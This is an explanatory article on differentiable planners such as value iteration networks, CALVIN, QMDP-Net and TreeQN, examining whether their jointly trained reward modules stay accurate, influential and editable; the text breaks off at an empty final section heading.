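# Differentiable planners trained end-to-end with a designated reward module

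## What are a differentiable planner and its reward module?

Some artificial agents choose actions by planning. They use a model of their surroundings to predict what each available action would lead to, score the outcomes, and take the action with the best score. A differentiable planner does this using operations that gradients can flow through, so the methods that train neural networks can also train the planner's inputs and parameters. Designers usually divide an agent with such a planner into parts that have different jobs. The reward module is the part they intend to output the immediate reward, which is how good it is to be in a state or take an action, leaving aside what happens later.

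The word "intend" matters in that definition because training adjusts the reward module to improve the agent's overall performance, and a number that improves performance need not be the reward.

### Rewards, values and value iteration

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probability P(s′|s, a) is the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, writes the reward as R(s, a, s′), so it can depend on where the agent was, what it did and where it ended up. Many authors drop s′ where the task allows. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

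A good policy earns a high discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives two reasons for discounting. With γ below 1, the sum stays finite even if the agent never stops, and earlier rewards count for more than later ones, which favours short routes. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the episode ends at the next step.

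The value of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state on. Under the best possible policy, values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The action value Q(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of the next state. A state's value is the value of its best action.

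For example, suppose an agent can move left or right in a corridor with cells 1, 2 and 3. Moving left in cell 1 leaves the agent where it is. Entering cell 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other move gives 0, and γ = 0.9. From cell 2, moving right earns the reward immediately, so V(2) = 1. From cell 1, the agent needs one more move to reach the same reward, so V(1) = 0.9. Moving left from either cell earns nothing and puts the agent in cell 1, so that move is worth 0.9 × V(1) = 0.81.

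| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Cell 2 | 0.81 | 1 |

Moving right has the higher value in both cells, though by only 0.09 in cell 1, and only because of the discount. Murphy works through a very similar strip of cells with other settings of γ, and the results apply here too. With γ = 1, all four action values equal 1 because the agent can always reach the goal later, so the values don't show which move is better. With γ = 0, only the move that enters the goal has a nonzero value.

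Value iteration computes these numbers by starting from a guess, say V = 0 everywhere, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to every state. In the corridor, the first sweep gives V(2) = 1 and leaves V(1) at 0. The second gives V(1) = 0.9, and the third changes nothing. The reward spreads backwards from the goal, one cell per sweep. In general, each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the procedure converges for γ below 1.

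### Fitting the parts first, or training everything together

Value iteration needs R and P, but in most interesting tasks nobody can write them down. The agent then has to learn a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and often a reward module. Many designs add a value module, intended to output the expected discounted sum of future rewards from a state, so that the planner can stop looking ahead after a few steps. The division is still standard. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, separates the world model, which predicts what an action leads to, from the agent, which selects actions for an objective.

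Staged training learns the parts first and plans afterwards. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) describe this in *Mismatched No More* as the template that many methods follow. The transition model learns to predict the next state, and the reward module learns to predict the reward received. In the corridor, a staged learner would record some moves, fit a reward function that gives a reward only for entering cell 3, and then run value iteration. This ties the reward module directly to the reward, at least in situations that the data cover.

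A model with lower prediction error is not necessarily better for control, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, because the agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. Lambert and colleagues named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The model is trained to maximise the likelihood of observed transitions, while the controller maximises a reward that plays no part in the model's training. Wei, Lambert and colleagues give an example from automated driving in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Developers typically build trajectory forecasting separately from vehicle control, and the combined system can fail even if each part passes its own tests.

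Joint training, also called end-to-end training, updates all the parts together to reduce a loss on the agent's final output. The argument for it is that a learned model will always contain errors, so the model and planner should be trained together to work around them. Mittal and Lee (2024), in *Differentiable Tree Search Network*, make this argument for an agent with four trained parts: an encoder that turns the observation into a latent state (an internal vector representing the situation), a transition model, a reward module and a value module. A single loss on the action values at the root of the search tree updates all four. The network outperformed a search whose world model was not trained jointly, in tests with limited training data on procedurally generated video games and a grid navigation task.

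*Enhanced Robot Planning and Perception through Environment Prediction* (2024), a robotics thesis, compares three ways to train a map predictor and a differentiable planner. The two can be trained together from scratch, separately, or in sequence, with the planner trained first and then frozen while the predictor trains on the planner's loss. The sequential option needs no ground truth about how the robots' targets move, and it may learn faster than training both from scratch. But because the predictor still learns from the planner's loss, its output is an accurate map only to the extent that accuracy helps the planner.

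Under joint training, nothing in the loss compares the reward module's output with the true reward unless designers add a term for it. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) acknowledge this in *Value Iteration Networks*, which describes neural networks with value iteration embedded in them. The rewards and transitions inside their planner are "not necessarily the true rewards and transitions in the task" and only have to produce a useful plan.

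### How a gradient passes through a plan

Backpropagation is the standard way to train a neural network. It starts from the error in the output and works backwards through every operation to compute the gradient, which is how much a small change in each adjustable number would change the error. Training then moves each number a little in the direction that reduces the error. Backpropagation works through value iteration because value iteration consists of additions, multiplications and maxima. Additions and multiplications pass the gradient back to their inputs, and a maximum passes it back to the largest input.

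Some planning procedures must be modified to make them differentiable. The search that Mittal and Lee build on expands only the most promising branches, so a tiny change in the parameters can produce a different tree and make the loss jump. They instead choose branches at random, with probabilities that vary smoothly with the parameters, and minimise the expected loss. *ViterbiPlanNet* (2026), which plans the steps of a task shown in instructional videos, replaces the hard maximum and the record of the best previous step with soft versions. Its transition probabilities are fixed and its planning layer has no trainable parameters, so the loss on the final plan trains the network that feeds scores into that layer.

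The error at the output comes from either imitation learning or reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, an expert supplies states and the actions to take in them, and the loss measures how far the agent's choices differ from the expert's. The agent never receives a reward. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions without being shown the right ones, and training uses the rewards it receives to improve its policy. Tamar and colleagues designed their network for either method, since both need only a policy that gradients can pass through.

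Designers can compare a reward module's output with the true rewards when they train on reinforcement learning data, which include those rewards, but not when they train on imitation data, which contain only behaviour. Wei and colleagues report that differentiable planners have seen limited use in reinforcement learning and wide use in imitation and in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an expert's actions.

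The corridor shows what an imitation gradient can do. Give the reward module one adjustable number per move, and start it at the truth: r(2, right) = 1 and the other three 0. Let the transition model be correct too. The agent turns action values into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value. In cell 1 the values 0.9 and 0.81 are so close that the agent moves right only about 52% of the time. The expert always moves right. So the loss is not at its minimum, and training will change rewards that were exactly correct. The probability of moving right depends on the gap Q(1, right) − Q(1, left), and tracing the rewards through the plan gives:

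gap = 0.1 × r(1, right) + 0.09 × r(2, right) − r(1, left)

A gradient step on this one demonstration therefore lowers the reward for bumping into the wall about eleven times as much as it raises the reward for reaching the goal. The agent imitates better, but its reward module represents the actual reward less accurately. A designer could avoid some of this drift by scaling up the action values before the softmax, so the example shows that drift can happen but gives little indication of how large it is in practice.

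### Three senses of keeping meaning

A network can also map observations straight to actions, without a reward module. One reason to include the module is performance. Mittal and Lee argue that dividing the network into parts cuts the number of parameters and makes it harder to overfit a small dataset. The other reason is that people might be able to read the module and change it. Ishida built a navigation planner that computes maps of reward and value while it decides, so an observer can see which places it scores as targets and which as obstacles. Wei and colleagues describe designers inspecting a learned model to understand an agent's behaviour and correct its failures. In principle, one could also give the agent a new goal by replacing the reward, keeping the transition model and planning again. This possibility also interests people concerned with the safety of more capable AI systems.

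These uses rely on different properties, and a module can have one without the others.

The reward module is accurate if its outputs match the true reward, including in situations not seen in training. Suppose every training corridor had its goal at the right end. A module that outputs 1 for entering the rightmost cell would match the true reward in all of them, but it would be wrong in any corridor with its goal at the left end.

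The reward module has influence if the agent's choices depend on it. An agent could contain a perfectly accurate reward module alongside a bypass path, a route by which information affects the action without passing through the module. If that path has learned to output "right" in every cell, setting all the rewards to 0 does not change the agent's actions. An observer who read the module would then learn about the corridor but not about how the agent chooses its actions.

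The module is editable if changing it changes the agent's goal in the intended way. A module can affect the agent's choices without being editable. For example, suppose an agent looks one step ahead and scores each move by adding the module's reward to 0.9 times a stored value for the next cell. The stored values are correct for the original task, 0.9 for cell 1 and 1 for cell 2. The module's rewards are accurate, and the agent's choice in cell 2 depends on them. Suppose we then edit the rewards so that entering cell 3 gives 0 and pushing left against the wall in cell 1 gives 0.05. The agent should go to cell 1 and keep pushing left. But in cell 1, moving right scores 0.9 and pushing left scores 0.05 + 0.81 = 0.86, so it moves right. In cell 2, moving right scores 0 and moving left scores 0.81, so it moves back. It alternates between the two cells forever and gets no reward, because the stored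 values are still those of the original task.

Some evidence from image classifiers suggests that joint training can damage properties like these. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as bone spurs in an X-ray, and then predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues compared joint training with two schemes that train the concept predictor separately. On one task, joint training had an error of 0.199, while the other schemes had errors of 0.240 and 0.243. On another task, it only matched the better of the two. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) then trained models with a single concept in the middle layer. The jointly trained model still passed along information about the answer beyond the concept itself. The paper concludes that joint training falls short on interpretability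 and on predicting answers from the concepts, and it questions whether people can reliably intervene on the concepts. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes joint training as often the best at classification, but with concepts that "can drift from their intended meanings".

It is unclear how far this carries over to planners. The classifiers drifted even though their joint loss included human labels for the concepts, and many jointly trained planners have no such labels for reward, so they could drift more. But a classifier's second stage can learn to extract almost any information from the concept layer, while a planner adds the reward module's output to a discounted sum and compares the totals, which leaves less room to use that output for anything else.

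## What does the reward map in a value iteration network learn?

A value iteration network finds paths on a grid. It takes in an image of the terrain, computes a reward for every cell, runs value iteration on those rewards and outputs a move. This grid of rewards, called the reward map, is the network's reward module. Tamar and colleagues trained the network mostly to imitate an expert that took shortest paths, so training shaped the reward map to help the network copy the expert's moves.

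### From an image to a move

The simplest version works in a grid world with a goal and randomly placed obstacles. The observation consists of two grids, one with a 1 at each obstacle and the other with a 1 at the goal. The network turns them into a move in six steps:

1. A small convolutional network computes the reward map. A convolution slides a small window of weights, the kernel, across an image and outputs a weighted sum at each position. Here the first layer has 150 kernels of 3×3 cells, and the second combines their outputs into one number per cell.
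2. Another convolution does the job of the transition model. Each action has its own 3×3 kernel, whose weights stand for the discounted probabilities of landing in each neighbouring cell. The output is an action value for every action in every cell.
3. The network takes the maximum over actions, which gives each cell a value.
4. It feeds these values back in, together with the same reward map, and repeats steps 2 and 3. The number of repetitions, K, is 10 for 8×8 maps, 20 for 16×16 and 36 for 28×28, so that information about the goal can reach every cell.
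5. It picks out the action values at the agent's position and ignores the rest.
6. A final layer, the reactive policy, turns those action values into probabilities for the eight possible moves.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to the following update, where d runs over the nine cells of the 3×3 neighbourhood:

Q(s, a) = Σ_d [uₐ(d) R(s + d) + wₐ(d) V(s + d)], V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a)

If the reward kernel u and the value kernel w for "right" are zero except at the right-hand neighbour, where u = 1 and w = γ, the update is exactly the Bellman equation for a move that always succeeds. But the learned weights need not be probabilities, and u and w need not be related. The grid-world network has ten action channels for eight moves, so a channel need not correspond to any one move.

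The reward map is harder to interpret than it looks. If we multiply both the whole map and the reward kernels by −1, every action value stays the same, so a negative number at an obstacle is a penalty only if the kernels make it lower the action values.

In the grid world, the reward map does influence the agent's moves. The kernels are the same for every terrain and the final layer receives only action values, so obstacles and goals can affect the move only through the map. Some other value iteration networks let information bypass the map. For a task that involves following links through an encyclopedia to a target page, Tamar and colleagues added the planner's scores to those of an ordinary policy that reads the page directly. Starting from the root page, the combined network succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries, and the ordinary policy alone on 1,025. The planner helped more when the agent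 started from a random page, where the combined network succeeded on 346 of 4,000 queries and the ordinary policy on 304.

### How well it plans

Tamar and colleagues trained the grid-world network on 5,000 random maps with seven shortest paths each. On new maps, they compared it with two networks that have no planner: a standard convolutional network and a fully convolutional one, whose first layer spans the whole image. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

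| Map size | Value iteration network | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

The networks differed much less in how well they predicted single moves than in how often they reached the goal. On 28×28 maps, the value iteration network got 11% of the expert's moves wrong and the fully convolutional network 9%, yet the fully convolutional network failed to reach the goal far more often. Tamar and colleagues explain that the value iteration network's errors fall on less important parts of the path. The value iteration network also reached the goal more often when trained by reinforcement learning. On 16×16 maps, it succeeded 82.5% of the time and the convolutional network 33.1%, even though the convolutional network had twice as many training iterations.

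In another experiment, the network had to find obstacles in overhead photographs of Martian terrain, where an obstacle was any cell containing a slope of 10 degrees or more. The network never received the elevation data used to compute the slopes, but it still succeeded 84.8% of the time. For comparison, Tamar and colleagues trained a classifier on the same photographs with the true obstacle labels and ran a shortest-path planner on its output, which succeeded 90.3% of the time. So the network learned most of what it needed about obstacles from the expert's paths alone. But these success rates measure only the paths, and Tamar and colleagues did not report how closely the reward map matched the slopes.

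*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar et al., 2016) plots the reward map learned for a grid world. The reward is very negative at obstacles, very positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. *Gated Path Planning Networks* (Lee et al., 2018) plots the map of another value iteration network, trained on mazes, and shows large negative rewards at walls and a large positive one at the goal.

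This is close to the reward a person would write for such a task. When Tamar and colleagues needed actual rewards for their reinforcement learning experiment, they chose +1 for the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other step. However, I don't think the wall penalty is there because joint training recovered the reward.

### Why walls get a penalty

In a real grid world, an agent that moves into a wall stays where it is. A value iteration network can't represent this, because each action has the same kernel in every cell. If "right" moves the agent one cell to the right on open floor, then in the planner's model it also moves the agent one cell to the right into a wall. Only the reward map distinguishes walls from open floor, so training lowers the reward at walls until the plans go around them. Tamar and colleagues note in a footnote that the network planned successfully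 anyway, "by appropriately shaping the reward". Lee and colleagues describe this penalty as a workaround.

For example, suppose the goal is two cells to the right of the agent, with a wall in the cell between. The agent can move in four directions, so going around takes four moves. Let γ = 0.9, and let the reward be 1 for entering the goal, 0 for open floor, and w for the wall. Going around is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, and going through the wall is worth w + 0.9, so the planner goes around only if w is below −0.171. If going around took 20 moves, it would be worth only about 0.135, and w would have to be below −0.765. With w = −1, the planner prefers a detour of any length to going through the wall.

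The true reward for pushing against the wall could be 0 here, since the agent already loses a move. The −1 encodes a fact about transitions, which is in the reward map because the transition model can't represent it. The demonstrations don't determine the size of this penalty, because −1 and −50 lead to the same path.

The penalty also makes the map harder to edit. Suppose training has settled on w = −1, and a designer then makes the goal worth 10 instead of 1. The shortest path is still the best one in the true task. But in the network, going around the wall is now worth 7.29 and going through it is worth −1 + 9 = 8, so the agent pushes against the wall and stays there.

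We can't tell from a plot of the reward map whether a penalty is a workaround of this kind or a true reward, because some tasks do penalise collisions. In those tasks, the map would look right even if the network had learned the penalty as a workaround.

One of Tamar and colleagues' extensions deliberately includes an estimate of long-term value in the planner's reward input. Their hierarchical network first plans on a scaled-down copy of the terrain, then gives the resulting values to the full-size planner as an extra reward channel. The extra channel carries information across the map faster. On 28×28 maps, the success rate rose from 97% to 98.1%, with 16 repetitions in the full-size planner instead of 36.

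### A separate module for blocked moves

To test how well the wall penalties work, Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, trained a value iteration network on 4,000 mazes and checked whether every available move in each state scored higher than every blocked one. In 24.6% of states, at least one blocked move scored as high as or higher than an available one.

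They take this as an unacceptably high chance of collisions, but it isn't a collision rate, because an agent can rank a blocked move above an available one and still take the correct route. In the example above, with w = −0.2, going around is worth 0.729, walking into the wall 0.7, and stepping back to the left 0.59, so the agent goes around. In mazes, however, agents did get stuck at false peaks in the value map. On average, only 75.6% reached the target in fully visible mazes, with large differences between training runs. Part of the reason may be that mazes have long detours, which need larger penalties than scattered obstacles do.

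Ishida and Henriques's alternative is CALVIN, the Collision Avoidance Long-term Value Iteration Network. It adds a module A(s, a) that predicts whether action a is available in state s. For an ordinary move, the action value becomes:

Q(s, a) = A(s, a) Σ_d P(d|a) [r(a, d) + γV(s + d)] + (1 − A(s, a)) r_fail

Here P(d|a) is the probability that action a moves the agent by d, r(a, d) is the reward for that move, and r_fail is a single learned number for attempting an impossible action. When A is 0, the action value is r_fail regardless of the value of the cell behind the wall, so making the goal ten times as valuable no longer sends the agent into the wall. CALVIN failed the ranking test in 1.6% of states and reached the target in 99% of the fully visible mazes.

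The extra structure needed extra losses. One trains the motion probabilities to match the movements in the demonstrations, and another trains the availability scores to match the expert's actions. In mazes that the agent had to explore, the success rate fell from 92.2% to 84.1% without the availability loss, and to 8.3% without the motion loss.

CALVIN's rewards and values, which Ishida and Henriques call fully interpretable, are easier to read than those of the original network, whose single reward map serves all actions and orientations. Their plots also show high rewards in unexplored cells, which are replaced by a single peak once the target comes into view. The task doesn't reward exploration, but the expert walked straight to a target that the agent couldn't see yet, and high rewards in unseen cells help the agent imitate that. When the agent could also face in eight directions, the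 network assigned the high reward in unexplored cells to one particular orientation. Ishida and Henriques suggest that this is because turning carries little penalty. Averaging over orientations makes the map look more sensible, but it hides the separate rewards for each orientation that the planner uses.

CALVIN also moves the goal from the reward to the availability module. The agent must take a "done" action at the target, and in the equations the reward for doing so successfully is the same everywhere. The target is the cell where "done" is available, so sending the agent to a different place would require editing the availability module rather than the reward.

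### One world, two transition models

An agent that doesn't know its own position needs a filter as well as a planner, and *QMDP-Net* (Karkus, Hsu and Lee, 2017) combines both in one network. The filter keeps a belief, which is a probability for each position the agent might be in, and updates it after every action and observation. The planner runs value iteration as if the position were known, then averages the action values using the belief as weights. Both components need a transition model, and *QMDP-Net* gives each its own transition weights, even though the agent obeys only one set of physical rules. It trains everything together by imitation.

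The two components learned different transition models. In an 18×18 grid where moves fail 20% of the time, the planner's transitions for a given action didn't match those of the robot's action with the same number. Forcing the two components to share weights sometimes produced worse policies. Since training changed something as concrete as the modeled effect of a move to suit the component that used it, there's little reason to expect the reward to stay fixed.

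The task that generated the demonstrations had a reward of +20 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting an obstacle and −0.1 per step. The learned rewards were also positive at the goal and negative at obstacles, but Karkus and colleagues report that they don't directly correspond to the true ones. They add that each learned reward has to be interpreted together with the planner's transition probabilities, which are also inaccurate.

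Some of this distortion may be useful. The QMDP planning method ignores the value of finding out where the robot is. If turning left is good in half of the possible positions and bad in the other half, its average value can fall below that of staying put, and the robot never moves. Karkus and colleagues showed that a wrong reward can fix this. In the standard QMDP planner, with no learning, they multiplied the penalty for staying put by 50 and the penalty for turning right by 10. Success in a 29×29 maze rose from 63.2% to 93%, and the reward earned under the original definition rose from 1.09 to 4.96.

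The trained network reached 98% in the same kind of maze, even though its demonstrations came from the QMDP planner, which reached 63.2%. But the training set contained only the planner's successful runs. When Karkus and colleagues included the failures, the network no longer beat the planner. So the network could learn a model that compensates for the planner's weakness, but only from demonstrations that excluded its failures.

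The learned model also depends on how many iterations, K, the planner runs. Karkus and colleagues trained a network with K = 90 on 30×30 grids and then used it on the floor plans of four real buildings. Doubling K raised the success rate in all four. Raising K to 450 increased the success rate further in two buildings but lowered it in the other two, in one case from 96% to 91.4%. With the true rewards and transitions, more iterations bring the values closer to the correct ones, but Karkus and colleagues point out that a learned model can overfit to the K used in training. The same reward map can therefore work well with one number of iterations and worse with another.

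### Planning without the Bellman update

Lee and colleagues asked whether the network needs value iteration. They kept the repeated convolutions but replaced the maximum over actions with a long short-term memory (LSTM) unit, whose learned gates control what it keeps from one step to the next. Their Gated Path Planning Network found optimal paths from 99.2% of positions in 15×15 mazes, compared with 93.9% for the value iteration network. With 10,000 training mazes instead of 25,000, it found them from 97.8%, compared with 90.3%.

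This network still begins with a map in place of the reward, but Lee and colleagues fed it only into the first step because supplying it at every step didn't help much. Later steps don't add its values into a discounted sum, so there is no longer any reason to call them rewards. A network can therefore plan well in these mazes without a reward module in any meaningful sense.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a good path planner doesn't need the structure of value iteration. That conclusion fits their mazes, which were fully visible. Ishida and Henriques tested partially visible mazes, training both the gated network and CALVIN with a loss that gave more weight to steps near the target. The gated network succeeded about 11% of the time and CALVIN 92%. The right structure seems to matter more when the task is harder to learn from examples.

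Another experiment by Lee and colleagues bears on the cause of the wall penalty. Their Hyper-VIN uses the maze to predict a separate kernel for each cell, so it could in principle learn that walls block movement, though a network that can represent the correct transitions doesn't necessarily learn them. Hyper-VIN proved hard to train, and with 20 repetitions it found optimal paths from 75.1% of positions, compared with 85.8% for the ordinary value iteration network and 94.2% for exact value iteration with the true model.

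The ordinary network also outperformed the algorithm it imitates in one case. When the agent had to turn before moving in a new direction, the network found optimal paths from 97.8% of positions, compared with 85.1% for exact value iteration. One possible reason is that exact value iteration uses an iteration on each turn, while the network's grid has no orientations and can carry information one cell further every iteration. Lee and colleagues took a preliminary look at the network's weights and rewards but couldn't explain why it handled turns so well. The description of the reward map as penalties and a goal came from favourable cases, and it doesn't explain everything these networks compute.

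### Networks with thousands of layers

Long paths need many repetitions, but the original network becomes very hard to train when the number of repetitions, K, is large. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, found that with 300 repetitions the original network almost never reached the goal in 25×25 mazes, even when the goal was near. They added shortcuts between distant layers and, during training, random exploration inside the planner. Their version reached the goal in 90% of tasks whose shortest path took 130 to 230 moves.

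*Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that predicts the transitions for each cell from the surrounding patch of maze, as Hyper-VIN did, but trains reliably. One change forces each set of transition weights to be positive and sum to one; without it, the gradients exploded. Another applies the training loss at many depths, starting from the number of moves that each path needs. With 5,000 repetitions in 100×100 mazes, the network succeeded on 88.7% of tasks that needed 1,200 to 1,800 moves. The original, gated and highway networks all scored zero on these tasks.

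Neither paper reports inspecting the reward map. The highway paper shows learned value maps, in which values far from the goal are higher than in the original network. Otherwise, both papers evaluate the planners by the paths they produce.

The reward map would be easy to inspect in the 5,000-layer network because its reward module looks at one cell at a time. If the maze and the goal are its only inputs, the module can output just three numbers: one for walls, one for floor and one for the goal. The same positive weights apply to rewards and values, so a negative number is a penalty. Wang and colleagues also trained a version with the same transitions in every cell, to measure how much the predicted transitions help. In that version, the wall number has to be low enough to keep plans out of walls. In the full network, the wall number would not matter if the transitions correctly blocked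 movement, so training would not push it towards or away from the true reward.

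## What do the reward and value parts of TreeQN compute?

A value iteration network needs a map with one cell for each place the agent can be. TreeQN plans with latent states instead, so it can work from the screen of a video game. It also learns by reinforcement learning, so its designers can train the reward module on real rewards. *TreeQN and ATreeC* (Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) treats the strength of that training as a setting to tune. Of two slightly earlier designs, one never trains its reward output on rewards and the other always does.

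### The Predictron and Value Prediction Networks

Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2016), in *The Predictron*, built a network that predicts returns, which are discounted sums of future rewards, and does not choose actions. It encodes an observation as a latent state and applies a learned model to it up to 16 times. Each application outputs a new latent state, an internal reward r, an internal discount γ and a value v. After k steps, the estimated return is:

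gᵏ = r¹ + γ¹(r² + γ²(… + γᵏ⁻¹(rᵏ + γᵏvᵏ)…))

The network's output is a weighted average of these estimates over different k, with learned weights. The main training loss compares the estimates with the return that actually followed and doesn't use individual rewards. Silver and colleagues accept that one internal step might therefore jump to the end of a corridor and have an internal reward larger than any real reward. In small mazes, where the network learned to predict the route of a fixed policy, it often added several moves in a single internal step, so the internal reward for that step can't be the reward for one move.

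The internal rewards were still useful, so a reward module can evidently improve performance without outputting actual rewards. When Silver and colleagues fixed all the rewards at 0 and the discounts at 1, predictions became much worse, both in mazes and in a simulated game of pool. They removed the two together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rewards alone contributed. They also used the full network to choose opening shots in pool from 256 options, and it pocketed 27 balls in 50 episodes, compared with 10 for an equally deep convolutional network.

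Another of their losses pulls the estimates for different k towards the weighted average. This loss needs no observed returns, and it improved the maze predictions. But estimates can agree and still all be wrong. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) studies updates that make a learned model and value function agree, and reports that naive versions can be useless or even harmful.

Oh, Singh and Lee (2017) trained the reward output directly in *Value Prediction Network*. For each step up to k steps ahead, their loss adds the squared errors in the predicted value, reward and action duration. A search tree chooses the actions and computes the value targets, but the gradient follows only the actions the agent took. The value loss therefore never changes the reward module's weights, although the value and reward losses both change the encoder and transition model that supply its input.

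In a game that gave 2 points for each goal collected and took away 0.2 for each time step, their network averaged 9.29 points with five-step planning. A deep Q-network (DQN), which maps observations to action values without a tree, averaged 8.66, and the best possible routes averaged 9.71. Training the reward module on extra data from a random policy improved performance slightly, which Oh and colleagues attribute to a smaller bias towards the agent's own behaviour.

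Plaat, Kosters and Preuss (2020), in *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey*, classify this network as a method that runs an ordinary planner on a learned model. They classify the Predictron and TreeQN as methods that learn both the model and the planning end to end.

### How TreeQN computes an action value

TreeQN builds a tree of every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed depth, usually one to three:

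1. Convolutional layers encode the observation as a latent state z, which has 512 numbers in the Atari experiments.
2. The transition model scales z to length 1 and computes a next latent state for each action. One layer, common to all actions, can represent changes that happen whatever the agent does: z_env = z + tanh(W_env z + b_env). A second layer has separate weights for each action: zₐ = z_env + tanh(Wₐ z_env).
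3. The reward module, a two-layer network, takes z and outputs one number per action.
4. The value module takes a latent state and outputs a weighted sum of its numbers plus a constant.
5. The network repeats steps 2 to 4 from each new latent state, with the same weights, until the tree reaches its full depth.
6. It then works back from the leaves to the root.

At the last level, an action value is the reward plus the discounted value of the leaf. Higher up, with z′ for the next latent state, it is:

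Q(z, a) = r(z, a) + γ[(1 − λ)V(z′) + λ b(Q(z′, ·))]

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, mixes the value module's direct estimate for z′ with the estimate from deeper in the tree. The function b averages the values of the next actions, weighted by their softmax, b(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ softmax(x)ᵢ, whereas value iteration takes their maximum. Averaging lets the gradient reach every branch below the action whose value is in the loss, not only the best one.

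This average is lower than the maximum, which affects what the modules have to learn. In the three-cell corridor, with true rewards, transitions and leaf values, a tree of depth 2 and λ = 1, TreeQN's formula gives about 0.82 for moving right from cell 1 and 0.77 for moving left, instead of 0.9 and 0.81. The order is right, but training pushes the outputs towards the correct values, and the network can reach them only if some number inside the tree becomes too high. A learned temperature could reduce this error by letting the softmax approach a true maximum, but Farquhar and colleagues found that it made no difference to performance and left the temperature at 1.

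### The loss and its reward-grounding term

TreeQN's main loss comes from n-step Q-learning. The agent acts for five steps in each of 16 copies of the game. The target for each action value is the discounted sum of the rewards that followed, plus the discounted value of the best action at the end of those steps, as estimated by an older copy of the network. The loss, L_Q, is the squared difference between target and prediction, and its gradient flows back through the whole tree to the encoder.

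L_Q constrains only the total. The network could satisfy it with rewards of zero everywhere and values that make up the difference. TreeQN has no separate policy that skips the tree, but the value module can serve as a bypass path, because the next latent state can carry information about the immediate reward. So Farquhar and colleagues added a grounding loss:

L = L_Q + η_r Σ (r̂ − r)²

Here r̂ is a predicted reward, r is the reward the agent received at that step, and η_r is the term's weight. The sum covers each level of the tree, but only along the actions that the agent took. In a game with four actions and a tree of depth 2, the value of the chosen first action depends on five reward outputs, one for that action and four for the possible second actions. The grounding term compares two of the five with real rewards. The other three receive gradients only from L_Q, but the same reward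 module produces them, and it can learn from real rewards when the agent tries those actions in similar situations. Oh and colleagues found that random data helped, which suggests that this indirect coverage is imperfect.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried state grounding, a loss with weight η_s that pulls each predicted latent state towards the encoding of the observation that actually followed. They searched over both weights on the Atari game Seaquest. An intermediate η_r raised the final score, while state grounding gave no benefit, so they used η_r = 1 and η_s = 0 from then on.

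Their explanation is that rewards appear both in the network's prediction and in the Q-learning target, so a more accurate reward output directly helps reduce the main loss. Latent states don't appear in any target, and matching them may compete with the main objective. This seems plausible, but they searched on one game and judged the weights by score, which doesn't measure how closely the predicted rewards matched the real ones at η_r = 1.

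ATreeC turns the same tree into a policy by applying a softmax to the action values at the root. During training, a critic that shares the encoder estimates the value of the current state. The grounding losses are the same as in TreeQN.

### What the scores say about planning

In the first test, an agent pushed boxes into goals on an 8×8 grid. It earned 1 point for each box in a goal, and lost 0.2 points for each move onto an obstacle and 0.01 for each time step. TreeQN learned faster than a DQN and ended with much better policies. Depth 1 already gave a large improvement, and depths 2 and 3 learned faster still and levelled off at higher scores. ATreeC did better than TreeQN, which sometimes moved back and forth between neighbouring positions, but ATreeC's results hardly changed with depth.

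The second test used nine Atari games. These are the scores for five of them:

| Game | DQN | Wider DQN | Value Prediction Network | TreeQN, depth 1 | TreeQN, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 3,465 | 3,909 | 5,628 | 9,302 | 8,241 |
| Enduro | 625 | 682 | 382 | 800 | 825 |
| Crazy Climber | 71,623 | 91,380 | 54,119 | 107,983 | 104,932 |
| Krull | 7,860 | 6,603 | 15,930 | 10,836 | 11,035 |
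| Frostbite | 3,968 | 3,493 | 3,811 | 2,254 | 581 |

The Value Prediction Network scores come from Oh and colleagues, who averaged their best five agents, while Farquhar and colleagues averaged all five of theirs. Scores in Krull and Frostbite varied too much between runs to support a conclusion. TreeQN beat the ordinary DQN in every game except Frostbite, and the wider DQN's results show that extra parameters don't explain the large gain in Seaquest.

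Trees of depth 1 already achieved most of the gain. They only add a predicted reward to the value of the next latent state, so they never compare sequences of actions. The Atari scores are therefore better evidence for splitting an action value into a reward and a next-state value, and for the extra reward loss, than for planning several moves ahead. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that deeper trees are hard to optimise when the latent state is large and the game is complicated.

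### The best branch is often not what the agent does

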